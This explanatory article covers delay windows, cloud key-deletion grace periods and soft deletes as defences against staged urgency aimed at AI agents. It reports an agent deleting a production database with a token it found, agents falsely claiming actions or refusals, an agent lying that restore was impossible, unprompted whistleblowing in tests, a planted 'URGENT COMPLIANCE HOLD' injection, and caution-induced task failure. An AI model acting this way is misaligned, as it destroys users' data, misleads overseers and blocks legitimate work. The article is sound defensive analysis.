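# Mandatory delay windows before irreversible actions as a defense against staged urgency

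## What a delay window is and what staged urgency is

A delay window is a waiting period that a system imposes between the order for an irreversible action and its execution, so that someone has time to notice and cancel the order. Cloud providers use delay windows before destroying encryption keys, banks before releasing some payments, and blockchain projects before applying code changes approved by vote. An action counts as irreversible if nobody can undo its effects without unacceptable expense, effort or harm.

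Staged urgency is an emergency or deadline that someone fabricates to provoke an action before anyone can check whether the action is justified. People have long been targets, as in authorised push payment (APP) fraud, where victims make the payment themselves, often because a caller has convinced them that their savings are in danger. Newer targets include AI agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by sending messages, moving money or deleting data.

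### An emergency on a Friday evening

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that sorts its shared files and answers routine email. Late on a Friday, when most of the staff have left, the agent opens a folder and finds memos, a chat log and a payment schedule indicating that the finance department will empty the employees' pension fund within the hour. According to one memo, the compliance officer is involved. According to another, the transfers will run from a single server and the bank cannot recall them. The agent has permission to wipe that server, and it can also send the files to a regulator and a newspaper. If the records are accurate, any slower response would come too late to prevent the theft.

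The records are forgeries. Whoever planted them wanted the server wiped or the files outside the company, and could do neither himself.

The case is invented, but parts of it have precedents in testing. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model sometimes decided on its own to report suspected wrongdoing to regulators, police and the media, according to Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh*. None of these reports reached a real regulator. *Why did my model do that?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a milder variant. A model polishing a funding pitch found a legal review showing that the company's main client used the product to surveil a whole population. Sometimes the model wrote its concerns into the email to the investors. Anthropic says that it has significantly changed its safety training since the Claude 4 models, so the 2025 tests are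 a poor guide to how often a current model would respond this way to a staged scenario. Anthropic still considers deception a danger, and its *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how it wants its models to behave, warns that Claude may face deception "designed to trigger harmful interventions".

Without the deadline, the Friday story would probably be exposed by Monday. A call to the finance director or a look at the bank's list of scheduled payments would show that it was false. The deadline makes these checks come too late to matter, and it makes waiting look like a choice to let the crime happen. The line about the compliance officer also discredits the person the agent would otherwise ask.

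*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) used simulated fraud to measure how often agents check such stories. The attacker, itself a language model, could reach the agent only through outside messages. It mixed invented urgency with false identities, appeals to authority and emotional pressure, and it raised its demands step by step, in one case from $50 for parking to a $3,000 deposit for surgery. In the easier tasks, relatives would deny the story if the agent contacted them. In harder tasks the agent could reach nobody, and in the hardest ones accomplices had taken over the channels and confirmed the lie. Every model tested carried out fewer than 32% of the possible checks. On the Chinese-language tasks, the attacker's success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

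These figures do not isolate the effect of a deadline, since the attackers combined it with other tactics. They are also evidence against the idea that an agent needs only time to check. DeepSeek-v4 checked more than any other model in its standard form, at 31.6%, and still lost money or credentials in 75% of the tasks. GPT-6 had a checking rate of 13.8% and lost money or credentials in the smallest share of tasks. Extra time is of little use to an agent that does not check, or that checks and then pays anyway, which is a reason to give someone else the chance to stop the action.

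### The parts of a delay window

A delay window opens when a system receives an order, such as to delete a database or pay a stranger. The system records the order and holds it as pending, before anything irreversible has happened. Whoever gave the order must not be able to change when the window ends. An agent's promise to wait is too weak, because agents misreport what they do. A study by He and colleagues found 195 cases, across 160 Chinese-language tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.6 claimed an action it had never taken, such as "I have already called the police". *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents recognise when to hold back, records agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused it. The system that executes the order therefore has to enforce the delay.

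Some systems apply a flat delay, which covers every action of a given type whether or not it looks suspicious. Others use a suspicion-triggered delay, which starts only when someone has grounds to suspect the order. The second inconveniences honest users less, but a convincing enough story raises no suspicion and so never triggers the delay.

The next part is the alert, which tells someone about the pending order. *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013) reports a design principle from an interview with Mary Lynn Garcia, who wrote a textbook on the physical protection of buildings and assets: "delay without detection is not effective". A wall without a sensor only slows a burglar down, and a thirty-day window that nobody hears about likewise only postpones the loss by thirty days.

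The alert goes to a canceller, a person or system with the power to stop the pending action. Cancellers can also fall for staged urgency. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted a fake "URGENT COMPLIANCE HOLD" in documents that agents read during legitimate tasks, and measured how often the agents then failed a task that they had completed without the notice. Gemini 3 Flash's failure rate was 9.8%, and rose to 86.3% when it was instructed to put caution first. The instruction also raised the rate for DeepSeek and GPT models, but by less. The agents were deciding about their own actions, not cancelling someone else's, but a canceller that stops everything that comes with a warning would probably also give an attacker a way to block legitimate work.

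Xiao's remedy was to have the agent check the warning against authoritative records before holding back. On 15 document tasks, this raised completion from 13–33% under the cautious instruction to 73–100%. However, the experiment gave the agents correct labels for which sources to trust, and a real company would have to work those out for itself.

If the window ends and nobody has answered, the system follows its default on expiry, which is either to carry out the action or to let the order lapse. Designers of software checks on agents face a similar choice, even when there is no time limit. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a check that can reject an agent's proposed change to data and send it back with feedback, at most twice. After two rejections, the next proposal goes through unchecked. This rule keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it also means that if the agent persists in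 a mistake, the mistaken change eventually goes through.

### The timing condition

The time from the order until a canceller becomes aware of it is the notice time. The response time is what the canceller then needs to check the grounds and cancel. A window can stop a wrong action only if the two together are shorter than the window:

*N* + *R* < *W*

where *N* is the notice time, *R* the response time and *W* the length of the window.

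Security engineers have used versions of this inequality for decades. Betts (1990), in *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, told planners to start with the response time, then identify the layers of defence and establish how long each would last. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, brought the approach to computer networks. His formula, P > D + R, requires protection to last longer than detection and reaction combined. In an article for Cyber Defense Magazine, Schwartau illustrates it with a jewellery store. The alarm registers a break-in after one second and the police need two minutes to respond, so the store's protection must last more than 121 seconds. An ordinary window pane adds no protection time, but glass that resists a hammer might add enough.

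A delay window has an advantage over the pane because the system's operator chooses its length, *W*, while how long the glass lasts depends on the burglar and his tools. The other two quantities are harder to control, and an attacker can act at the hour when they are worst.

*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) opens with the hijacking of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome on 17 February 2014. The co-pilot took over the plane and told ground control that he was heading for Geneva. He landed there at 6:02 in the morning without an escort from the Swiss Air Force, which did not operate before 8am on weekdays, during lunch breaks or at weekends. The hijacking was known almost immediately because the co-pilot announced it, but the air force could not respond in time. A company has much the same problem if its alerts arrive on a Friday evening when nobody is in the office.

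Farhang and Grossklags also collected figures on how long defenders take to notice an attack without an alert. Among 150 publicly reported malware and hacking incidents with exact figures, the average time to discovery was 198 days and the shortest was ten hours. Defenders discovered only about 23% of the attacks within 20 days. If people noticed pending orders at that rate, a 20-day window with no alert would end before anyone noticed the order roughly three times in four. The comparison is rough because intruders hide, while a pending order is usually in a log where anyone with access can find it. The sample is also a small part of the 1,795 malware and hacking incidents in the database they used, none of them later than 2016.

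Meeting the condition does not guarantee a good outcome. The canceller may still believe the forged records and let the order stand.

### Delay, undo and approval

Two other protections resemble a delay window, and products often mix them.

| Protection | While people check | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The action has not happened yet | Usually, the action goes ahead |
| Undo | The action has already taken effect | The action stands |
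| Approval | The action has not happened yet | The action stays blocked |

A delay window whose orders lapse on expiry belongs in the bottom row, as an approval requirement with a deadline attached.

Where undo works, it is the most comfortable of the three because nobody has to wait. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes how Replit's coding agent deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin in July 2025. Replit restored it from saved checkpoints. The agent had falsely told Lemkin that restoring it was impossible, and a less persistent customer might have believed it. A manager at Rubrik, which sells a "rewind" function for agents' mistakes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to reverse. In the Friday example, a backup might restore the server, but it could not retrieve files from a newspaper.

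Soft delete is partly an undo and partly a delay. The system marks data as deleted but keeps it recoverable for a set time. For the people who use the data, the deletion has already happened and they need an undo, but the final erasure is still pending.

If an action requires approval, it doesn't happen until someone approves it. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people supervise AI agents, developers label each type of action beforehand. Uploading a file is labeled as always irreversible, so the user must approve it. Scrolling never is, so the agent does it without asking. Clicking a button might be, so a second language model judges whether to ask the user. Requiring approval protects well when the supervisor is away, but it halts legitimate work until they return. It also leaves the decision to one person, who may read the same forged memos and see the same deadline as the agent.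 With a delay window, the action goes ahead unless someone objects, so legitimate work can continue over a weekend, but a dishonest order will also go through if nobody notices it.

### Two ways in which waiting could help

The first is that the decider calms down. Someone who has just heard that his savings are disappearing may think differently an hour later, even if he has learned nothing new. This would work without an alert or a second person. Experiments are needed to test whether it happens. For language models, even the mechanism is doubtful, since a model does not keep processing a decision between calls.

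A delay also allows time for information and people to arrive. *Claude's Constitution* notes that Claude cannot always verify a claim, gather more information, take time to reflect, or consult trusted colleagues before acting. Anthropic concludes that the model should prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over taking drastic action on its own. A delay window could make some of these steps possible if someone uses the time to investigate.

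A delay window helps against staged urgency because it gives a false prediction time to fail. According to the forged memos, the pension fund will be stolen within the hour. If the hour passes before the window closes and the fund is still there, an agent or a canceller who looks again has a strong reason to distrust the rest of the memos' claims. A careful forger will have an explanation ready for why the theft was postponed, but each new memo is something else that someone can check.

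Decisions can be rushed even when nobody has faked the urgency. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that give up safety rules when a legitimate but urgent task runs into an obstacle. A flat delay covers these cases too, because it doesn't require anyone to tell a false emergency from a real one.

### What to ask of a delay window

The first questions are who receives the warning and whether the person or program that gave the order can suppress it. If an attacker has taken over an account, an alert sent to that account warns the attacker. Who can cancel the order is a separate question, because the people who hear of an order often lack the authority to stop it.

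A delay can also do harm when the emergency is real. *SentryBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in public-safety work, includes attacks that try to trigger an unwarranted response and attacks that try to make the agent dismiss a genuine emergency. A delay reduces the danger from the first kind but can add to the harm from the second. Many systems therefore include an emergency exception, a rule that shortens or skips the delay when someone claims an emergency. One of the benchmark's attacks is a false message from an authority that reads "dispatch override, skip verification". If such a claim is enough to trigger the exception, an attacker can use staged urgency to get around the delay.

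The last thing to look for is a harmful action the window doesn't cover. A delay on deleting a database may not apply to a command that overwrites every record in it. In the Friday example, a company could delay wiping the server until Monday and still lose control of the files, because the email to the newspaper is sent immediately.

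## Waiting periods before cloud encryption keys are deleted

Encrypted data cannot be read without the right key. Destroying the key leaves the encrypted files in place but makes them permanently unusable, along with any backups encrypted under that key. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* describes such data as "crypto-shredded" and warns of outages, because some services need their key to start.

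Many companies keep their encryption keys in a cloud provider's key management service, which encrypts and decrypts data on request. The provider usually generates the key, and the customer has no copy. The customer also may not know how much data depends on a key. Amazon Web Services (AWS) doesn't track how much data a customer has encrypted under each key, so an administrator has to infer it from past usage. A single command to delete a key can therefore make an unknown amount of data permanently unreadable, which is why the large providers impose a waiting period before the deletion takes effect.

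### Deleting a key in AWS

AWS Key Management Service always imposes a waiting period before deleting a customer's key. An administrator, or a program with the right permission, schedules the deletion and chooses a period of 7 to 30 days. The default is 30 days. AWS may take up to 24 hours after the period ends to delete the key.

According to AWS's *Schedule key deletion*, the web console shows administrators a warning with the number of selected keys that were recently used, and they must tick a box to confirm. On the command line, a single command schedules the deletion. The response in AWS's example gives the key's identifier and deletion date, but no warning about recent use. An AI agent would probably use the command line, so it would have to check for itself when the key was last used.

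Once someone schedules a key for deletion, its state changes to "pending deletion". While the deletion is pending, nobody can encrypt or decrypt with the key, and AWS rejects any attempt to enable it. AWS logs both the scheduling and the eventual deletion in CloudTrail, the customer's activity log.

Customers have to set up any alerts themselves. AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* explains how to get an email when a person or program tries to use the key during the waiting period. The email doesn't identify the key or the attempted operation, so the recipient has to look up both in the log.

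This alarm depends on someone needing the key. Khanal and Pulipaka's *Monitor and remediate scheduled deletion of AWS KMS keys* describes a setup that sends an email as soon as anyone schedules a deletion. People then find out much sooner, provided that the customer has installed the setup in every AWS region where it keeps keys. The setup can also cancel each deletion automatically, so the key is kept even if nobody responds, whereas normally it would be deleted. However, this also cancels legitimate deletions, and staff have to switch the setup off to carry one out.

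Anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion until the waiting period ends. Cancelling leaves the key disabled, according to AWS's *Cancel key deletion*, and an administrator has to enable it separately before applications can use it again.

### Stopping use at once

When a customer schedules an AWS key for deletion, the key stops working immediately, so an application that needs it fails while someone can still cancel. If the key worked until the last day, customers who had forgotten that an application needed it would find out only after losing the data. An attacker who controls the inbox that receives the alerts can delete them, but he cannot easily hide that a payroll system has stopped running.

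The failures can come late, though, because many AWS services use the main key only to unlock a data key, which encrypts the data. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a server. The server's hardware holds the unlocked data key while the disk is attached, so the disk keeps working after the main key becomes unusable. The error appears only when someone detaches the disk and tries to attach it again. If that first happens two months after the deletion was scheduled, even a 30-day waiting period has ended. A company that relies on failures to reveal the mistake would then learn of it too late to cancel the deletion, whereas an email alert sent at scheduling could have warned it in time.

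Some uses of a key scheduled for deletion produce no error. An asymmetric key pair has a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting. Customers can download the public key and give it to outsiders, who are not notified when someone schedules the pair for deletion. Outsiders can keep encrypting messages during and after the waiting period, but nobody can decrypt the messages once AWS has deleted the private key. AWS warns that its alarm cannot detect this use.

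Scheduling a key's deletion disables the key immediately, which can also cause an outage. Suppose the forged memos in the Friday example had claimed that thieves were about to decrypt the payroll files, and that the agent could stop them only by deleting the key. If the agent schedules the deletion, the files remain recoverable for at least a week, but applications that need the key may start failing that evening. The waiting period delays an attacker who wants to destroy the data, but it doesn't prevent disruption, which lasts until someone both cancels the deletion and re-enables the key.

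Because a key can be disabled without being deleted, there is less reason to rush its deletion. If a thief has gained access to a key, the urgent task is to stop him from using it. Disabling the key does that immediately, and an administrator can reverse it. Deleting the key as well adds no protection in the next hour. Someone faking an emergency could argue that the thief has administrator rights and would simply enable the key again, but a thief with those rights could also cancel a scheduled deletion. An agent that handles key emergencies therefore needs permission to disable keys but not to delete them, although it can still be tricked into causing an outage.

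AWS and Google Cloud recommend disabling a key before deleting it in ordinary cleanup too. AWS advises customers to watch the log for failed attempts to use the disabled key, because infrequent processes may depend on it. A key can stay disabled indefinitely, so a customer can wait as long as it takes for a rare process to run and fail.

### Who chooses the length

In AWS, whoever schedules the deletion also chooses the waiting period. A manipulator would naturally ask for the minimum of seven days, and a deceived agent might see no reason to refuse. An administrator can restrict the choice with a condition key, AWS's term for a test in an access policy. AWS's example policy rejects any deletion request with a waiting period of 21 days or less, which leaves 22 to 30.

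AWS rejects a new deletion request for a key that is already pending deletion, so nobody can shorten a running window directly. But someone with permission to both schedule and cancel deletions could cancel the deletion and schedule it again, cutting a remaining wait of 25 days to seven. Under the example policy, the new window would have to be at least 22 days.

In April, AWS (2026) announced that it now records the last use of every key, and added a condition key based on this record. An administrator can use it to forbid the deletion of any key that applications have used in the past 90 days. This is a strong defence against a false story, since a memo cannot change the date on which an application last used the key. The rule does not protect a key needed only for a yearly task, because that key looks idle for most of the year. AWS's example policy also forbids disabling recently used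 keys. This could do harm in a real emergency such as a leak, because staff would have to change the policy before they could disable the key. A company can avoid this by applying the rule only to deletion.

### Copies in several regions and imported keys

AWS customers can keep copies of a key in several regions, one as the primary and the others as replicas. Scheduling the primary's deletion makes it unusable immediately, but its waiting period does not begin until AWS has deleted the last replica. Each replica has its own waiting period, so deleting the whole set takes at least 14 days from the first request. If a replica remains, the primary can stay unusable and undeleted indefinitely, according to AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*. Losing a single replica matters much less, because the customer can recreate it from the primary.

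Some customers generate the secret part of a key, the key material, themselves and import it into AWS. They can delete the imported material "at any time" (AWS, *DeleteImportedKeyMaterial*), and the key stops working without any waiting period. AWS considers this deletion reversible because the customer can import the same material again. But if the customer's copy has been lost or destroyed by an attacker, the deletion immediately makes the data permanently unreadable.

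Deleting the whole key, rather than just its material, does involve the usual wait. If the deleted key was symmetric, meaning it both encrypted and decrypted, a new key made from the same material cannot decrypt the old data, because AWS ties each ciphertext to metadata unique to the original key. Customers can rebuild asymmetric keys, and keys used to authenticate messages, if they have kept the original material.

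### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud also has a default of 30 days, but customers can choose anything from 24 hours to 120 days for most keys, and as little as zero for keys reserved for imported material. They choose the window when they create the key and cannot change it later, according to Google Cloud's *Key version states*. This is safer against staged urgency than AWS's approach, because the customer sets the window before any emergency arises. An organisation can also impose a minimum window on all its new keys and require staff to disable a key before scheduling its destruction.

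In Google Cloud, as in AWS, a key stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion, and canceling the deletion restores it in a disabled state. Each request deletes only one version of a key, and a new version is created each time customers periodically replace the key material. After the waiting period ends, remnants may stay in Google's systems for up to 45 days, but the customer cannot recover them.

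Microsoft's Azure cloud keeps keys in vaults alongside passwords and certificates. A deleted key is at first only soft-deleted, which means it can be recovered for 7 to 90 days. The customer fixes the length of this period when creating the vault, and the default is 90 days. Microsoft says the long default gives customers time to notice an accidental deletion and respond.

Unlike the other two providers, Microsoft lets customers end the window early. Anyone with the "purge" permission can destroy a deleted key immediately, so a manipulator who controls an account that can both delete and purge keys can destroy one with two commands. Microsoft suggests giving the purge permission to a different, trusted role so that no one person can destroy a key alone. Purge protection, an optional setting, is a firmer safeguard because it blocks purging until the full period has passed. It is off by default,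 although most Azure services that use keys from a vault require it.

Once a customer turns on purge protection, nobody can override it, not even Microsoft, according to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection*. An attacker therefore has no emergency exception to exploit. A customer with a genuine reason to destroy a key quickly must also wait, but the deleted key is inaccessible in the meantime.

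| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of window | 7 to 30 days | 24 hours to 120 days | 7 to 90 days |
| Default length | 30 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Who chooses the length | Whoever orders the deletion | Whoever creates the key | Whoever creates the vault |
| Can anyone shorten it? | Only by cancelling and scheduling again | No | Yes, by purging, unless purge protection is on |
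| Can applications use the key meanwhile? | No | No | No |
| If nobody responds | AWS deletes the key | Google destroys the key version | Microsoft purges the key |

The maximum window lengths matter most for rarely used keys. If someone orders a key's deletion just after a quarterly process has used it, the next use is about three months away. An AWS window will have closed long before then, and a 90-day Azure window may close a day or two too soon. Only Google's 120-day maximum leaves a comfortable margin, and the customer must have chosen it in advance.

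### Who can cancel

All three providers let the deletion proceed if nobody objects. This is sensible for ordinary cleanup, since most deletion requests are presumably genuine and a key that nobody has missed for a month is probably safe to lose.

The same account can often both order a deletion and cancel it. AWS's *Control access to key deletion* describes how to give key administrators both permissions, and any identity with full access to the service already has them. Google Cloud's administrator role for keys likewise covers both destroying and restoring them. This helps someone who notices their own mistake, but it adds little protection against staged urgency, because an agent that still believes the forged memos has no reason to cancel its own order.

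An attacker who has taken over an administrator's account might be able to remove other employees' permission to cancel a key's deletion, because AWS allows changes to the key's access policy while deletion is pending. A company can reduce these risks by giving the permissions to schedule and cancel deletion to different people or programs, and by letting neither edit the policy. The canceller needs an identity within the AWS account that holds the key, because AWS's *cancel_key_deletion* rules out cancelling from another account. A security team that works from a separate account should arrange this access in advance.

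These waiting periods protect only the key. Someone who must wait 30 days to destroy a key may still be able to delete the database encrypted with it, and providers set separate grace periods for database deletion.

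## Grace periods for deleting projects and databases, and the PocketOS incident

Google Cloud customers keep their servers, databases and files in projects, each with its own permissions and billing. Shutting down a project eventually destroys everything inside it, so Google Cloud waits 30 days before making the deletion final.

### Shutting down a Google Cloud project

According to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, a project becomes unusable as soon as someone shuts it down. Google Cloud disconnects it from its billing account, holds it for 30 days, then permanently deletes it and its data. During those 30 days, anyone with permission to restore projects can cancel the deletion. Shutting down and restoring require separate permissions, so a company can give them to different people, as it can with the permissions for encryption keys.

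Customers can shut down a project in the web console, on the command line, or through Google Cloud's application programming interface (API), which accepts requests directly from programs. They have to type the project's ID to confirm in the console, but a single request is enough through the API. The 30-day grace period applies in every case.

Google Cloud emails the person who ordered the shutdown and anyone the customer has listed as a technical contact. If an AI agent gave the order from its own account, the email to that account may go to an inbox that no person reads. A company with no technical contact on file would then learn of the shutdown only from the outage, which could take weeks if the project is rarely used. Customers can also turn on warnings that appear when someone tries to delete a project whose recent activity suggests it is important. An agent can ignore these warnings,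 but a lien blocks the shutdown until someone with the right permission removes it.

Some of the data may disappear long before the 30 days are over. Files in Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service, may be gone after seven days, so for those files the window in the timing condition is seven days. Pub/Sub, which passes messages between programs, may also delete data early. Someone who discovers the shutdown on the tenth day can still restore the project but may find the files missing.

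Cancelling the deletion does not end the outage immediately either. Google Cloud says services can take up to 36 hours to work fully again, and some sign-in systems up to three days. An administrator also has to reconnect the billing account by hand. One customer's forum post, *Cloud Run europe-west1 deployments failing with "Project has been deleted* (2026), describes a project that someone deleted by accident on 13 June and restored within a few hours. Services already running kept working, but the customer could not deploy new versions in one region because Google's system still treated the project as deleted. A single post does not show how often this happens. But as with encryption keys, an attacker who only wants to cause disruption can do so despite the window.

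### Deletions that skip the 30 days

The 30-day period applies only when someone deletes the whole project. Resources deleted individually follow their own rules. Google Cloud recommends deleting resources individually to customers who want to keep a project's ID, because nobody can reuse the ID once the project is gone.

Customers who shut down a Google Cloud project can recover its Oracle databases during a recovery period, but databases they delete directly are lost permanently, according to Google Cloud's *Shut down and restore a project with Oracle resources*. Oracle charges continue during the recovery period, while deleting the databases before shutting down the project stops the charges immediately. Someone could exploit this by staging a financial emergency. A message claiming that a forgotten database is costing the company thousands of dollars an hour might persuade an agent to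 delete it permanently.

Closing a billing account can also destroy data. Odunsi asked on Google's developer forum, in *Billing restored but Compute Engine resources missing*, where their company's virtual machines had gone after it re-enabled billing. The reply explained that closing a billing account stops the paid services in every project that uses it. Some resources may then be deleted, and restoring the project within 30 days may not recover them all. An agent that handles only invoices could therefore do much the same damage as one with permission to delete projects.

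### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent used a similar gap at Railway, a company that hosts software and databases for its customers. One customer was PocketOS, a small business that makes software for car rental companies to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

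The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It found that some login details did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that stores a database. To do this it needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete production data, the live data that customers depend on. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, and Railway deleted the production volume. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

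The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, the date the AI Incident Database gives, although some reports give the wrong date. Crane wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon" in a post that Cape Argus (2026) dates to 25 April. In the same post, he calls 23 April the day before the incident and describes the trouble his customers had that Saturday morning.

Crane noticed almost at once, and within ten minutes he had written publicly on X to Railway's chief executive, who replied that this should not be possible. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

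Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours. Crane used that figure for the time since the deletion, during which Railway had not told him whether it could recover the data. By the time he posted, PocketOS had restored the old backup, and its customers were working again with large gaps in their records. The complete outage may therefore have been shorter than 30 hours, while the loss of recent data lasted longer. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Railway took two days to recover the data. Crane announced the recovery in a post that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates to 27 April.

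The PocketOS incident did not involve staged urgency. In Crane's account, nobody sent the agent a forged message, set it a deadline or claimed there was an emergency. The incident is evidence of what happens when an agent makes a destructive mistake and no delay window covers the action, but not of how often a false emergency would succeed.

### A window in the dashboard only

Railway already had a delay window for deleting volumes. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the dashboard, Railway's web interface, but a program that deleted a volume through the API got no such period.

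On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the API had always carried out authenticated requests immediately, and that customers' automated scripts relied on this. Customers could have learned of the difference from Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, which warned that the request would permanently delete the volume and all its data. But the agent later said it had not read the documentation.

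Railway's staff also knew that API deletions had no recovery period. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume through the API and asked for help in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to the dashboard.

The delay applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, where people work slowly enough to have second thoughts. Programs could delete a database through the API immediately, before anyone had read their logs. This may have made sense when the programs were scripts that engineers had written and tested, but an AI agent composes its requests as it goes and tends to send them through the API.

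Crane noticed the deletion in less than ten minutes, but without a delay window he could not have been fast enough to stop it. A 48-hour window would have left him almost two days to investigate and cancel.

### Backups, tokens and blame

Crane and Railway give different accounts of the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so both disappeared together, and quoted its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had made the backups "look unavailable" in the interface, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. He didn't say which copy Railway used to restore the PocketOS database, so it is unclear whether the ordinary backups survived. Either way, Crane could not reach a recent copy himself that weekend.

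Railway's eventual recovery of the data also doesn't mean the deletion was safely reversible. A Railway employee had told the customer on 13 April that the same kind of deletion was permanent, and for more than 30 hours Crane did not know whether he would get his data back. Recovery that depends on the provider finding a copy is much less dependable than an undo button that works for 48 hours.

They also disagree about the token. Crane complained that every Railway token gave full access to the API. According to Abdelwahab, customers could create tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, such as staging. PocketOS had the broadest kind, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make these options obvious. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the deletion. But Crane's complaint is partly right, because these limits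 restrict where a token works, not which actions it allows. He needed a token that could change domains but not delete data. Railway offered finer permissions only for outside apps that customers connect to their accounts.

Computing reports that many users on X partly blamed PocketOS for trusting an agent with critical work. PocketOS had also left a powerful token where the agent could find it, though Crane says he didn't know how powerful it was. Such oversights are common, and a delay window is useful partly because it still works when the customer has made one.

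### Railway's 48-hour soft delete

After the incident, Railway extended the dashboard's delay window to the API. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API are now soft-deleted for 48 hours. Abdelwahab writes that all deletions now work this way and that Railway also delays deleting the backups.

Customers can undo a pending deletion in the dashboard, as Abdelwahab's post shows. When someone deletes a volume, Railway also emails the account's address a restoration link that works for 48 hours, according to a reply in the support thread *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026). That can be too short for a company that closes at weekends. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Crane was paying attention, but if nobody had checked the dashboard or the account's email until Monday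 morning, the volume would have been gone.

A pending deletion can also look like a failed one. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer called meirelon got a message that a volume was deleted, saw it still on the list, and concluded that the request had failed. Meirelon kept repeating the deletion and worked out what was happening only after the fifth attempt. An AI agent could draw the same conclusion and might then look for a more drastic way to remove the data, such as erasing the files on the volume. Meirelon suggested a message saying that Railway had queued the volume for deletion and would keep it for 48 hours, which would reduce this risk. A manipulated agent would also learn from it that someone can still reverse its action.

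The window causes problems for some legitimate users. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer could not redeploy a service because the deleted volume still counted towards the account's storage limit. The customer needed the service back as soon as possible and asked how to force the deletion. A force option would solve this problem but would also give an attacker a way around the window. Railway could instead stop counting volumes awaiting deletion towards the limit, which would require some extra storage.

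Restoring the data also has to work in practice. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer describes accidentally deleting the volume of a development database. The customer managed to attach the soft-deleted volume to a service but could not get the data back. This may have been a user error rather than a fault in the window, but either could leave someone with only a few hours left unable to recover the data. Companies would do well to practise a restoration on unimportant data before they need one.

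### Protection that does not depend on the agent

The agent's instructions failed to prevent the deletion. According to Crane, both the project's rules and Cursor's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, prohibited destructive actions that the user had not requested. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model composes such explanations after the event, and He and colleagues found agents giving false accounts of their own actions.

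A delay that Railway enforces works even if the agent misreads or ignores its instructions. Railway's API handles a valid request the same way whether it comes from a careful engineer, a confused agent or an agent acting on a forged memo, so the PocketOS incident is relevant to staged urgency even though it involved no manipulation. If an agent deletes a volume because of such a memo, the data will still be there for 48 hours. Someone else has to notice the deletion within that time and recognise that the emergency is false.

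Crane wants providers to be stricter and require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, for example by text message or email. This approval requirement would have prevented the PocketOS deletion altogether. With Railway's soft delete, the application would presumably still have lost access to its database until someone restored the volume. However, many companies run scripts that create a test database at night and delete it an hour later. An approval requirement would make those scripts wait for a person, while a soft delete lets them finish. For production databases, which companies seldom delete on purpose, Crane's proposal seems the better choice, and a provider could combine it with soft delete.

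Railway also encourages customers to connect agents through a dedicated server that offers a fixed set of tools and uses tokens that expire quickly. The server can restrict only the agents that use it, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The PocketOS agent found a token on the user's machine and sent its request straight to the API. As long as agents can find such tokens, they can bypass the server, so the API needs its own delay window.

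### The UniSuper deletion

The provider can also cause a loss without an order from the customer. On 20 May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's own account and took the company offline, according to a note introducing The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). The article describes an earlier, more destructive case in which Google Cloud deleted a large part of the computer systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund.

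Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains the cause of UniSuper's outage. In early 2023, Google staff set up a private cloud for UniSuper on a Google service that runs customers' virtual machines with VMware software. They used an internal tool and left one field blank. The system filled in a fixed one-year term, a default that nobody knew about at the time, and automatically deleted the private cloud when the year was up. The disruption began on 2 May 2024 and lasted about a week, during which members could not access their pension accounts, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud blames “combination of rare issues” for customer's mysterious outage*.

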